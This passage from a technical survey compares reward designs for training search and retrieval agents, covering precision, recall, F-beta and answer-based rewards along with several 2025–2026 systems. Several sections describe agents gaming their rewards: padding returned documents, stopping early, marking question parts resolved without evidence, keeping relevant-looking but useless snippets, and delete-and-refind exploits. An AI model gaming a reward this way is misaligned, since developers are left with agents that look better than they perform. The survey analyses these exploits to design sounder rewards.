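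SAAS and EG-GRPO both compare rollouts on the same question, which avoids having to choose one standard for all questions. But SAAS has only been tested with a limit of five searches per question, while the LexiHorizon agent averaged 55 tool calls. On searches that long, all four attempts may be wrong, in which case SAAS would have no minimum to compare with and would apply no penalty.

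## Search models that return documents instead of answers

Most of the agents described so far answer the question themselves. Some developers instead use one model to search and return a set of documents, and another to read them and write the answer. The search model can then be small and cheap to run, while the answering model can be a commercial one that outsiders cannot train. The split also keeps failed searches out of the answering model's context window.

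Returning documents instead of answers also creates a new way to exploit a recall reward. An agent that answers from its own results risks a wrong answer if it collects too much irrelevant text, but a model that only returns documents doesn't face that risk. Since extra documents never lower recall, a model rewarded only for recall does best by returning everything. This is context stuffing in the returned documents rather than in overlong queries like DeepRetrieval's.

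### Weighing precision against recall

Precision, the share of the returned documents that are gold, fails in the opposite way when it is the only reward, because a model that returns a single gold document and stops gets a perfect score. The F-beta score combines precision with recall, and β sets how much recall counts:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

With β at 1, precision and recall count equally. Suppose a question has five gold documents. One model returns 100 documents, including all five, and another returns six, including four of the five.

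| | Recall | Precision | F1 | F2 | F4 | F10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 documents, 5 gold | 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| 6 documents, 4 gold | 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The short list scores higher until β reaches about 8.6. At β = 10, the long list scores higher, so a model earns more reward by sending 94 more documents to gain one more gold document. Weighting recall heavily enough therefore restores the incentive to stuff the context.

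Writing the same formula in numbers of documents shows when padding pays:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × gold documents returned / (β² × all gold documents + all documents returned)

Each added document increases the denominator by 1, but it increases the numerator only if it is gold. Adding it raises the expected score if its chance of being gold is greater than this threshold:

threshold = gold documents returned / (β² × all gold documents + all documents returned)

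For the list of six, the threshold is 36% at β = 1, 15% at β = 2, 5% at β = 4 and 0.8% at β = 10. Only one of the other 94 documents (about 1.1%) is gold, so adding them raises the score only at β = 10.

The threshold also falls when the model has found little. If only one of the six documents were gold, the threshold would be 1.2% at β = 4, and the same 94 documents would nearly be worth adding. If none were gold, any document with some chance of being relevant would raise the expected score. The incentive to pad is therefore strongest for a model that searches badly, as many do early in training.

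### Context-1: from recall towards precision

The search-database company Chroma (2026) used an F-beta reward to train Context-1, a 20-billion-parameter model built on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. Context-1 searches a collection over several turns, deletes passages from its context to make room for new ones, and returns a ranked list. Chroma trained it on more than 8,000 artificial tasks, many of which require combining clues from several documents.

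The reward weights recall 16 times as heavily as precision at the start of training and 4 times as heavily by the end. In the formula above, this corresponds to lowering β from 4 to 2, which would raise the threshold for the list of six from 5% to 15%. Chroma favours recall because an answering model can ignore an irrelevant document but can't recover a missing one. The heavier weight at the start is meant to encourage broad exploration, even if the model collects many irrelevant documents.

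The developers describe several ways an agent can still behave badly, and a remedy for each:

| Behaviour | Remedy |
| --- | --- |
| Making one or two broad searches and returning whatever they find | Credit for every gold document seen during the search, even if the model later deletes it |
| Returning documents on the right topic that don't contain the answer | A bonus of 1 point for returning a passage with the answer |
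| Deleting passages one at a time over many turns | A penalty of 0.1 for each deletion call after three in a row, up to 0.5 |
| Continuing to search when little is left to find | A penalty that grows from 0 at 64 turns to 0.5 at 128 |
| Retrieving the same passages again | A search tool that leaves out passages it has already returned |

Chroma does not report how often these behaviours occurred or how the scores changed without each remedy. The credit for documents seen during the search also gives the model the usual incentive to keep searching. The penalty for long searches hardly counteracts this, because it starts at 64 turns and the trained model averages 5.2. The context limit probably does more to discourage long searches, because the model has to delete old passages before it can read many new ones.

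The company's own measurements show large gains over the model it started from:

| | gpt-oss-20b | Context-1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall, documents seen during the search | 0.640 | 0.739 |
| Recall, documents returned | 0.361 | 0.641 |
| F1 of the returned documents | 0.307 | 0.487 |
| Returned documents contain the answer | 54.1% | 79.8% |

Most of the improvement came from returning more of the gold documents that the model had already found. The original model returned about 56% of the gold documents it saw, and Context-1 returned about 87%. F1 rose too, so padding the results with extra documents doesn't explain the gain. But an F1 of 0.487 with recall of 0.641 implies a precision of roughly 0.4, so more than half of the returned documents were probably not gold.

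The table can't show how much the reward contributed because the comparison covers two training stages together. Context-1 first learned to imitate searches by larger models, then went through reinforcement learning.

### Limiting the list to ten passages

T-Tech's *T-Search* (2026) describes a search model trained on recall alone. The model has 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active at a time. The developers truncate its final list to ten passages instead of adding precision to the reward.

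If the reward counts only those ten, the limit removes most of the incentive for context stuffing. In a full list of ten, precision and recall both depend only on the number of gold passages, so adding precision to the reward wouldn't change which of two lists scores higher. However, the list may still include eight irrelevant passages when a question needs only two.

T-Tech also tried rewarding precision or F1. The agent learned to search less and stop early, which raised its reward but left it with less of the evidence. Suppose an agent has found two of five gold documents and returns only those, for an F1 of 0.57. It then runs another search and adds all three results to its list. If one of them is gold, F1 rises to 0.60, but if none is, F1 falls to 0.40. Stopping is therefore safer unless the search is likely to find another gold document.

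An agent that could recognize the useless results would leave them out, so the search would not lower its F1. F1 should therefore discourage searching mainly when the model is bad at selecting documents. Chroma addresses this problem by giving credit for documents seen during the search, separately from the reward for selection. T-Tech gives no scores for the failed runs, so it is unclear how large the effect was or whether weighting recall more heavily would have prevented it.

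Fixed rules block some other shortcuts. The agent works in rounds and starts each one with only the question and its saved passages in context. It must run at least five searches and save at least one passage before starting a new round, and it can't repeat a query. Except in the last round, it can't finish while half or more of the question's parts are unresolved. But the agent itself lists which parts are resolved, so it could get around this rule by listing a part as resolved without evidence.

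In the developers' own tests, imitation raised average Recall@10 on seven benchmarks from 41.5% to 49.0%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 56.0%. The number of searches per rollout rose from 14–17 to 24–28. Some of the extra searches evidently helped. On English questions held out from training, best-of-four accuracy rose from 47% to 65%, although the reward did not depend on the answer.

### s3: rewarding documents that improve the answer

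Precision and recall depend on labels and don't measure whether the answering model can use the documents. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *s3*, reward a search model for the answers that another model writes from its documents. (The first author is the same Jiang who led the work on DeepRetrieval.)

The 7-billion-parameter searcher starts with the results for the user's question. It then writes further queries, selects up to three documents from each set of results, and decides when to stop. A frozen model, which training leaves unchanged, answers from the selected documents. The reward is called Gain Beyond RAG. RAG, short for retrieval-augmented generation, here means searching once with the original question and answering from the top results:

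gain = accuracy with the searcher's documents − accuracy with the top three documents for the original question

Accuracy is 1 if the frozen model's response contains a reference answer and 0 otherwise. The program first searches the response for a reference answer as a string, then uses a language model to check if it finds no match.

Suppose the frozen model reads the ordinary search results and answers "New York" to the question about Sang-Wook Cheong. When the searcher gives it Cheong's page and "History of Rutgers University", it answers "New Jersey". The gain is 1, although document recall would be only 0.5 because the history page has no gold label.

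The subtraction has no effect in training because Jiang and colleagues kept only questions that the frozen model got wrong with ordinary retrieval, so the second term is always 0. The reward therefore measures only whether the frozen model answers correctly, which makes it an outcome-only reward based on another model's answer. The baseline matters only for choosing the questions. The reward also never penalizes the searcher for making a correct answer worse, because training leaves out the questions that ordinary retrieval already solves.

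s3 was trained on about 2,400 questions, while Search-R1 used about 170,000. The 2,400 came from a pool of 70,286 left after filtering 169,615 questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The 2,400 figure somewhat understates the data s3 needed, since the filtering step first had to test the frozen model on all 169,615. Training s3 took 114 minutes on five GPUs, compared with an estimated 3,780 minutes for Search-R1.

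To compare the searches alone, the team gave the documents that each system retrieved to the same answering models:

| Correct answers, average of six datasets, in % | Qwen2.5-7B answers | Qwen2.5-14B answers | Claude 3 Haiku answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary retrieval with E5 | 48.5 | 50.6 | 51.1 |
| Documents from Search-R1, 7 billion | 54.0 | 56.4 | 57.8 |
| Documents from s3 | 56.1 | 57.6 | 58.9 |

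The s3 searcher was trained with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, but its documents also helped the other two models. Its lead over Search-R1 is small, and on MuSiQue, where scores are lowest, Search-R1's documents led to more correct answers with all three models. s3 also had eight results per search to choose from. With only three, the number Search-R1 normally gets, s3 averaged 57.9% with Claude 3 Haiku, almost the same as Search-R1's 57.8%. That s3 reached this accuracy with so little training is a stronger result than its lead.

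### How s3 compares with a retrieval reward

Jiang and colleagues argue that retrieval scores such as recall and NDCG are disconnected from the quality of the answer, but their results support this only weakly. Claude 3 Haiku answered 52.3% of questions correctly with DeepRetrieval's documents and 58.9% with s3's. However, DeepRetrieval used BM25, while s3 used the stronger E5. Compared with ordinary retrieval on its own search engine, DeepRetrieval gained 8.2 points and s3 gained 7.8.

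DeepRetrieval and s3 also scored close to each other on five medical datasets, at 75.8% and 76.6%, when the collection included medical sources. Neither had trained on medical questions. These comparisons show that a model trained on a retrieval score can find documents that improve answers. They don't establish that a retrieval reward is as good as s3's, because BM25 leaves more room for improvement than E5.

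### What the answer-based reward still depends on

The s3 reward needs no gold documents, but it needs reference answers and a reliable way to recognize a correct response. With exact match as the reward, the average with Claude 3 Haiku fell from 58.9% to 50.5%, slightly below ordinary retrieval. A frozen model often answers in a full sentence, which exact match rejects. Exact match agreed with human judgments on only 15.8% of samples, compared with 96.4% for the looser check.

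The reward also depends on the frozen model. If that model can't combine two pages, the searcher gets no reward for finding both. The model may also be able to answer a question without documents but get it wrong after reading misleading passages. A searcher would then get the full reward merely for leaving those passages out. Bad documents can lower accuracy considerably. Claude 3 Haiku answered 50.3% of questions correctly when it reasoned step by step without documents, but only 44.1% with ordinary BM25 results.

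Chroma decided against an answer-based reward partly because a wrong answer doesn't show which model failed. That reward would also have required an extra model call for every rollout.

Extra text in the context lowers the s3 searcher's reward only if it leads to a wrong answer. The searcher's selection step limits the amount of text instead. Without this step, accuracy fell on four of the six datasets but rose slightly on Natural Questions and 2WikiMultiHopQA, while the answering model received 2.6 to 4.2 times as much text. On those two datasets, a reward based only on accuracy would have been higher with the longer context.

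### MemRetriever: searching, filtering and stopping

A combined reward can use both document labels and answers. Jiang, Li and Li (2026), in *MemRetriever*, train a 4-billion-parameter model to search an assistant's stored conversations, for example to find the name of a restaurant that the user once mentioned. (This is a different team from the one behind s3.) Each part of the work has its own reward:

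- **Searching:** The model earns the increase in the share of gold facts that its evidence covers, minus a small charge for queries.
- **Filtering:** It loses 0.6 for each gold fact it removes. If it removes none, it earns 0.1 for each discarded snippet, up to 0.3.
- **Stopping:** It earns a score for the answer that GPT-4.1-mini writes from the final evidence.

Format errors also cost 0.05 each, up to 0.3.

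The filtering reward went through two earlier versions. The first measured how similar the remaining snippets were to the gold evidence in wording and meaning. The model learned to keep snippets that looked relevant but lacked the key facts, so the reward kept rising while the answers did not improve to match, which is reward hacking. The second version counted only snippets that supported a gold fact. The model stopped keeping the unhelpful snippets but began deleting necessary evidence along with duplicates, so Jiang and colleagues added the penalty for lost facts.

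The model can still exploit the final formula. If it retrieves three irrelevant snippets and then deletes them, it gains 0.3 minus the query penalty, although its evidence hasn't changed. On a question with one gold fact, it could also delete the fact for −0.6 and find it again for +1. The six-turn limit restricts both exploits, and the paper reports neither. Penalizing irrelevant snippets in the final set, instead of rewarding deletions, would remove the first exploit, and crediting each gold fact only once would remove the second.

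The developers, who work for the company MemTensor, report these results on two tests of conversational memory:

| | LOCOMO: Recall@5 | LOCOMO: correct answers | LongMemEval: Recall@5 | LongMemEval: correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary retrieval, top five | 73.0% | 80.5% | 91.5% | 77.2% |
| MemRetriever, imitation only | 78.8% | 78.5% | 89.3% | 76.6% |
| MemRetriever, after GRPO | 80.6% | 83.0% | 90.5% | 81.9% |

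Reinforcement learning improved the answers by about 5 points on both tests but raised recall by less than 2. Higher recall didn't always mean better answers. On LOCOMO, the model trained only by imitation found more of the evidence than ordinary retrieval but led to fewer correct answers. On LongMemEval, the fully trained model led to more correct answers than ordinary retrieval despite slightly lower recall.

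This fits the idea that filtering and stopping matter as well as finding documents, but the paper doesn't test the three rewards separately. The amount of text alone doesn't explain the results either, because after GRPO, average token use was lower than ordinary retrieval's on LOCOMO (673 vs. 761) but higher on LongMemEval (662 vs. 472).

### SID-1: a reward for speed

Rumpf and Dauncey (2026), in *Training SID-1 to beat GPT-5 at search with 1k+ QPS RL*, describe a model from their company, SID, that returns a ranked list of documents. Its reward depends on speed as well as on whether it finds the right documents and ranks them correctly. They don't give a formula for the reward or report any cases of the model exploiting it.

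During training, the number of searches per attempt rose from about 5 to 20, but the number of turns stayed at three or four. The model learned to send several searches at once, which takes little more time than sending one. A reward for speed can therefore reduce waiting without reducing the number of searches or the amount of text they return. By the company's own measurements, the model takes about 5 seconds on hard questions.

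Rewarding a good ranking doesn't necessarily prevent padding either. NDCG, for example, doesn't fall when irrelevant documents are added below all the gold ones. Preventing padding would require a limit on the length of the list or a penalty for each document.

### Measuring evidence per token

Bashir and Agrawal, in *Making Search Agents Faster and Smarter*, charge for tool calls instead of time. Their planner, developed at the company Contextual AI, searches until it has enough evidence and then answers. It is a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on Natural Questions and HotpotQA with this reward:

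reward = exact match × max(0, 1 − 0.15 × ln(1 + tool calls))

A correct answer earns a reward of 0.90 after one call, 0.73 after five and 0.54 after 20, while a wrong answer always earns 0. The first call lowers the reward for a correct answer by about 0.10 and the twentieth by less than 0.01, so the penalty discourages needless searches on easy questions without ruling out long searches on hard ones.

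Bashir and Agrawal rejected two simpler formulas. Adding a bonus for few calls would give some reward to a quick wrong answer. Multiplying exact match by 1 − 0.25 × tool calls would give a correct answer after five calls a negative reward, lower than the reward for a wrong answer. Their own formula penalizes calls, but one call can contain several queries, so the planner may be able to search more without a larger penalty by putting more queries into each call.

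In the company's tests, the penalty reduced average tool calls from 1.9 to 1.6 on five question-answering datasets without hurting accuracy. On BrowseComp-Plus, a harder benchmark with a fixed document collection, planners trained by reinforcement learning alone scored about 46.5% with or without the penalty. The best planner scored 50.1%, but it had first learned from a 235-billion-parameter model, and Bashir and Agrawal attribute most of the improvement on that benchmark to this step.

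They also propose a measure called Cumulative Evidence Recall (CER-C), which they use for evaluation and not as a reward. It is the area under a curve of the share of gold documents found, measured after every 10,000 tokens of context. Suppose one agent finds three of five gold documents in the first 10,000 tokens, a fourth by 20,000 and the last by 30,000. Its recall at those points is 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Another agent finds none in the first 20,000 tokens and all five by 30,000, so its recall is 0, 0 and 1. Both end with full recall, but the first has the higher CER-C.

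On BrowseComp-Plus, the trained planner scored 0.340 with the fastest search setup, slightly above the untrained planner's 0.332 with the strongest one. With the strongest setup, the trained planner scored 0.443.

Unlike recall, CER-C falls when irrelevant text delays an agent in finding the gold documents. As a reward, it would discourage an agent from filling its context early in the search. But text added after the last gold document would not lower the score, so an agent could still search for too long or add unneeded documents to the set it returns.

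## A controlled comparison of four ways to assign credit

A new search agent usually comes with its own base model, training questions and document collection, so a higher score than Search-R1's may have little to do with the reward. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Yibo Zhao and colleagues (May 2026) removed most of these differences. They retrained Search-R1, whose reward depends only on the final answer, along with three methods that assign credit to single searches: GiGPO, IGPO and Tree-GRPO. (This is a different team from the one behind the Cheong example, whose first author is also called Zhao.)

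All four methods used the same code, the same 9,000 questions from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA, and the same copy of Wikipedia. The agents made eight rollouts per question, each limited to four turns. The test covered 4,125 questions from five datasets, with four attempts per question. However, the team adjusted the learning rate for each method to keep training from collapsing.

### How the three methods credit a search

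Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) introduced GiGPO in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) introduced IGPO in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, and Ji, Ma and colleagues (2025) introduced Tree-GRPO in *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

- **GiGPO** finds points in different rollouts where the agent was in nearly the same situation, and compares what it did next. Each action's score is the reward the rollout eventually earned, reduced for every step in between, and the resulting advantage is added to the usual one for the whole rollout.
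- **IGPO** measures how probable the model considers the reference answer before and after each search, and rewards the search for the increase. A search also gets credit for later gains and for the F1 of the final answer, both discounted for delay.
- **Tree-GRPO** restarts rollouts from randomly chosen intermediate points, so that several of them share their first searches and then branch. It compares the final rewards within each tree and across all trees for the question, and adds the two advantages.

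None of these methods directly rewards document recall. GiGPO and Tree-GRPO only redistribute credit for the final answer. IGPO comes closest to a retrieval reward, because a passage that states the answer usually makes that answer more probable. Unlike an answer-hit reward, IGPO can also reward finding Sang-Wook Cheong's own page if that page makes "New Jersey" more probable. The study therefore tests whether step-level credit helps in general, and recall rewards only indirectly.

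### Exact match in five settings

The team used three base models and two formats for search commands. In the Hermes format, which the instruct models could already use, a search is a structured function call. In the simpler Search-R1 format, a search is a query between two markers.

| Average exact match, in % | Search-R1 | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, Hermes | 49.49 | 47.23 | 49.12 | 44.63 |
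| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Hermes | 45.20 | 44.58 | 33.77 | 41.81 |
| Qwen3-8B, Search-R1 format | 42.40 | 45.44 | 42.87 | 44.87 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Search-R1 format | 39.60 | 41.21 | 38.13 | 41.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base, Search-R1 format | 45.52 | 43.54 | 29.70 | 40.53 |
| Mean of the five settings | 44.4 | 44.4 | 38.7 | 42.6 |

The outcome-only method had the best average in three of the five settings, but it tied with GiGPO when averaged over all five. Step-level credit didn't consistently improve performance, but the results don't show that it always hurts.

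Many of the gaps are too small to rank the methods. In the fourth setting, increasing the training batch from 32 to 64 questions raised Search-R1 from 39.60% to 44.93%, putting it ahead of the other three methods. That 5.3-point gain is larger than any gap between the methods in that setting, and about twice DeSA's gain over the published Search-R1 scores. With Qwen3-8B, Search-R1 also scored 7 points higher in the Hermes format than in its own. Testing each question four times reduces evaluation noise, but it doesn't measure how much the results would vary if training were repeated.

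Search-R1's lead is more convincing in the first setting, where Zhao and colleagues tried five batch sizes from 32 to 512 and Search-R1 scored highest at each.

Tree-GRPO may also have an advantage that the table doesn't show. Ji and colleagues estimate that it produces about 1.5 times as many rollouts for the same number of tokens and searches, because its rollouts share their first searches. Comparing the methods at eight rollouts each would not account for that saving.

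### IGPO's uneven results

IGPO's scores ranged from 49.12%, almost level with Search-R1, to 29.70%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the base model followed instructions too poorly for its answer probabilities to be a useful guide, which would make the reward mostly noise.

The weakest agent overall had the best score of the four base-model agents on PopQA (43.27%), whose questions need only one fact. But on MuSiQue, whose questions need several, it scored 6.90%, compared with 25.20% for Search-R1. It averaged exactly one search per question, so it had apparently learned to stop before it could find a second page.

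Wang and colleagues, by contrast, report that IGPO consistently outperformed strong baselines, including GRPO. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but IGPO came last in both of the new study's settings with that model.

A difference in the formula may have contributed. The 2025 paper rewards the increase in the answer's probability, averaged over its tokens, while the new study describes a reward for the increase in the logarithm of the probability:

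| Change in the answer's probability | Reward from the probability | Reward from the logarithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.009 | 2.30 |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.69 |

With the logarithm, a search that makes a very unlikely answer slightly less unlikely earns more than one that makes a plausible answer almost certain. Zhao and colleagues didn't compare the two versions, so it is unclear how much this mattered. A later method, *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026), uses the gain to decide which partial rollouts to continue, combining ideas from IGPO and Tree-GRPO.

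### Whether training improved the queries

An agent can answer more questions correctly without writing better queries, for example by reading the search results more carefully. To examine the queries separately, Zhao and colleagues ran the four Qwen3-8B agents from the first setting on 2,000 new questions with gold documents. At each search, they gave the untrained model the same search history, asked it for the next query, and compared the results.

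| | Search-R1 | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recall of the untrained model's queries | 41.73% | 40.00% | 43.62% | 42.55% |
| Recall of the trained agent's queries | 37.23% | 49.58% | 43.09% | 39.76% |
| Overlap with earlier results, untrained | 7.87% | 7.64% | 36.02% | 8.66% |
| Overlap with earlier results, trained | 4.20% | 10.48% | 40.15% | 26.51% |
| Searches per question | 2.00 | 1.67 | 3.00 | 2.05 |
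| Exact match | 63.98% | 63.50% | 66.08% | 59.50% |

Training lowered the recall of single queries for Search-R1 and Tree-GRPO, and slightly for IGPO. Only GiGPO clearly improved it, by almost 10 points. These results somewhat support the argument behind DeSA that rewarding only the answer doesn't reliably teach a model to search.

But recall per query is an imperfect measure for an agent that searches several times. The paper doesn't specify whether a gold document counts again when a later query also finds it. If it does, repeating a successful query keeps recall high, while searching for the next piece of evidence can lower it. Part of Search-R1's drop could then come from its more varied queries, since it was the only agent whose results overlapped less after training.

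Higher recall per query also doesn't necessarily lead to more correct answers. GiGPO's queries had 12 points higher recall than Search-R1's, yet the two agents were about equally accurate. IGPO's queries were no better than the untrained model's, but it answered the most questions correctly, probably because it made more queries. The paper doesn't report recall over whole rollouts, so it's unclear which agent ended up with the most evidence.

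### Why GiGPO searched less

Zhao and colleagues attribute GiGPO's short searches to its discount on delayed rewards. Suppose the discount is 5% per step and two rollouts on the Cheong question both answer "New Jersey", one after two searches and the other after four. Both start from the same situation, so GiGPO compares their first searches. The first search is worth 0.95² = 0.90 in the shorter rollout and 0.95⁴ = 0.81 in the longer one. After normalization, the advantages are 1 and −1. The discount therefore penalizes extra searches, but only when the answer is correct, because a failed rollout gets a reward of 0 whatever its length.

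The same comparison could explain the better queries, since an agent that needs to finish quickly has to find the evidence in fewer attempts. It is less certain whether GiGPO identifies the useful searches. Feng and colleagues developed it for simulated households and online shops, where an agent often returns to exactly the same room or page. In their household experiment, over 65% of the situations recurred. Search histories are seldom identical, so Zhao and colleagues matched them by text similarity.

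This matching can group searches that followed different evidence. *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) identifies such differences in history as a key problem with step-level comparisons. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, adds that GiGPO's gains on its original benchmarks do not by themselves show which steps caused success.

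### Why IGPO over-searched

With a limit of four turns, IGPO averaged three searches per question. This was probably the most the limit allowed, since no agent tested under it averaged more. IGPO still averaged three when the team raised the limit to 32 for testing.

Zhao and colleagues attribute this to rewarding every search. If the final answer is wrong, the outcome contributes little or nothing, and the gains from the searches determine the direction of the update. Suppose the agent considers "New Jersey" 5% likely before its first search. That probability rises to 15% with Cheong's page, to 70% with the Rutgers page, and to 75% with a third page that mentions New Jersey again. The 2025 formula gives gains of 0.10, 0.55 and 0.05. The third search was unnecessary, but it still earned 0.05 because it made the model more confident.

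This explanation is incomplete, because the gains before normalization add up to the total change in probability, which is 0.70 here. A search that leaves the probability unchanged adds nothing to that total, and normalization turns a below-average gain into a penalty. The reward therefore favours confirmation in some groups of rollouts, but it does not favour more searches in general.

Over-searching seems to depend on the training settings as well as the reward. In other runs, IGPO averaged only about 1.5 searches with batches of 64 or more questions. When the team trained the agents with a limit of eight turns, IGPO averaged 2.7 searches and Search-R1 averaged 4.0, although Search-R1 receives no reward for individual searches.

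The high overlap also has a simpler cause than the reward. Once an agent has found the relevant pages, almost any further query on the subject is likely to return some of them again. Given the same histories, the untrained model's queries overlapped with earlier results almost as often as IGPO's did, 36% compared with 40%.

### Correct answers without the evidence

The largest training problem in the study came from the document collection. Search-R1 and many later agents use a copy of Wikipedia from 2018. Zhao and colleagues checked it against the gold documents of HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA and found that it lacked 295,331 of those documents. As a result, 3,321 of the 9,000 training questions had gold evidence that no search could retrieve.

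Such questions would do little harm if the agent always failed them, because eight equal rewards give no training signal. But when the team trained Search-R1 on the incomplete collection, it answered 1,697 of them correctly at least once:

| Result of the eight rollouts | Questions | Effect of the outcome-only reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All wrong | 1,624 | No training signal |
| Some right, some wrong | 866 | Reinforces the rollouts with the right answer |
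| All right | 831 | No training signal |

The 866 mixed groups are almost 10% of the training set. If the correct answers in these groups came from memory or luck, the update reinforced searches that found nothing useful and penalized others that were no worse but were followed by a wrong guess.

Some questions are easy to guess. One example in *Process vs. Outcome Reward* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) is which of two films, *Il Coraggio* or *Shark Monroe*, had the director who died later. An agent that picks a film at random is right half the time. In a group of eight random guesses, the chance that all are right or all are wrong is below 1%, so nearly every such group would produce a training signal.

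Some of the correct answers may not have been guesses. A rollout that misses the gold document can still find the answer elsewhere, such as on the page "History of Rutgers University" in the Cheong example. Zhao and colleagues say only that the signal from these groups may largely reflect guessing, and they don't report how many of the rollouts found other evidence.

The other methods had similar numbers of mixed groups: 890 for GiGPO, 698 for IGPO and 859 for Tree-GRPO. The counts probably understate the problem for IGPO and GiGPO. IGPO can produce a signal even when every answer is wrong, because the searches still change the answer's probability. GiGPO can produce one when every answer is right, because its discount favours the rollout with the fewest searches. On questions the model answers from memory, this teaches it to search less.

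### What completing the collection changed

The team added the missing documents and retrained all four methods. They also trained on only the questions whose evidence was in the original collection, once using that collection and once using the complete one. The paper's tables label these two runs inconsistently, so the middle column gives both scores. All the agents were Qwen3-8B models in the Hermes format, and all the tests used the complete collection.

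| Exact match, in % | All questions, incomplete collection | Answerable questions only | All questions, complete collection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search-R1 | 43.69 | 45.81 and 46.09 | 49.49 |
| GiGPO | 44.11 | 45.81 and 46.03 | 47.23 |
| IGPO | 43.70 | 46.84 and 47.87 | 49.12 |
| Tree-GRPO | 42.57 | 44.00 and 44.89 | 44.63 |

The incomplete collection, a fault that had gone largely unnoticed, affected scores about as much as the choice of method did in this experiment. Completing it raised scores by 2.1 to 5.8 points, with an average of 4.1, while the best and worst methods differ by 4.9 points on the complete collection. Zhao and colleagues conclude that completing the collection matters more than the choice of method, but only Search-R1 and IGPO gained more than 4.9 points. The team ran this experiment with one base model, and with the Qwen2.5 base model the choice of method made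 a difference of almost 16 points.

The middle column helps explain the gain. Leaving out the questions without evidence raised every method's score by 1.4 to 4.2 points, even though it removed more than a third of the training data, so those questions were harming training. IGPO improved the most, as one would expect if it had been learning from more of them. For Search-R1, restoring the documents added another 3.4 to 3.7 points, probably because the agent could then learn from the questions that had been left out.

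The incomplete collection also hid the differences between methods. When the team trained and tested the methods on it, the four scores were within 1.1 points of each other, and Search-R1 fell from first place to third.

### How retrieval rewards would treat missing evidence

Zhao and colleagues did not train an agent on document recall or answer hits, so the comparison here is an inference from the formulas and not an experimental result. Suppose the collection has Cheong's page and the history page but not the gold page on Rutgers:

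| Rollout | Document recall | Answer hit | Exact match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finds Cheong's page, answers "New York" | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Finds Cheong's page and the history page, answers "New Jersey" | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Finds nothing relevant, guesses "New Jersey" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Searches for "New Jersey universities", answers "New Jersey" | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Document recall never rewards the guess. With one gold page missing, the highest possible score is 0.5, which does no harm in itself because the rollouts that found Cheong's page still score above the rest. If both gold pages were missing, every rollout would score 0 and the question would contribute nothing to the update, which is better than learning from a guess.

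The reward would still give no credit for some correct follow-up searches. An agent that reads Cheong's page and then searches for Rutgers gets no more reward than one that stops after the first search. If a third of the training questions were like this, the agent would often get nothing extra for following up. Penalizing searches would make this worse, because the second search would then lower the agent's reward.

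The answer-hit reward does not depend on a guess in the final answer, but it does reward a guess in the query, as in the last row. Accidental hits also make up a larger share of all hits when evidence is missing from the collection. Suppose that with the complete collection, 60% of rollouts find the Rutgers page and another 10% retrieve only a passage that mentions New Jersey by chance, so one hit in seven is accidental. If the Rutgers page is missing and no other page gives the evidence, every remaining hit is accidental, and the update reinforces only accidental hits on that question.

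Document recall is therefore the safest of the three rewards for questions with missing evidence. Its labels also let a program check before training whether each gold document is in the collection, which isn't possible with reference answers alone.

### An earlier study that favoured step rewards

Zhang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2025, that rewards for single steps work better than rewards for the outcome and need less data. Their method, ReasonRAG, averaged 34.4% exact match on the same five datasets, compared with 32.8% for Search-R1. By their count, ReasonRAG was trained on about 5,000 questions and Search-R1 on 90,000.

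ReasonRAG uses GPT-4o to explore many possible steps for each question and estimates the value of each one from where it leads:

value of a step = the average, over several continuations, of F1 of the answer × α^(number of steps)

With α at 0.9, a correct answer after three steps is worth 0.73 and one after five is worth 0.59. A language model scores the partial reasoning against the reference answer, which avoids playing out every continuation. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the resulting 13,289 pairs of better and worse steps, making the better step in each pair more probable and the worse one less probable. As in the 2026 study, no reward depends on the gold documents.

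The two methods therefore differ in much more than the reward. ReasonRAG learns from steps written by GPT-4o, a stronger model, while Search-R1 learns from its own attempts. Copying GPT-4o doesn't fully explain the result, because a model trained only to imitate the preferred steps scored 23.9%. But the experiment can't separate the effect of step rewards from the effects of GPT-4o's exploration and DPO.

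The document collection also gave ReasonRAG an advantage. Zhang and colleagues added content from PopQA, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA to the 2018 Wikipedia, whereas Search-R1 had trained without this content. In the 2026 study, training on the incomplete collection lowered Search-R1's score by 5.8 points, much more than ReasonRAG's lead of 1.6. Zhang and colleagues write that they ran a released Search-R1 model, but their scores on PopQA, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA are identical to those Jin and colleagues published. If they took these scores from the earlier paper, Search-R1 was also tested without the added documents.

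Zhang and colleagues made a closer comparison by training an outcome-only agent themselves. With 5,000 training questions, it scored 21.3%, slightly below the untrained model's 22.0%. With 10,000, it scored 32.0%, compared with 34.5% for ReasonRAG in the same table. The outcome-only agent gained almost 11 points when its training set doubled, so it may have kept improving with more questions. These results support the claim that ReasonRAG needs fewer training questions, but they don't show that step rewards produce a better agent once both have had enough training.

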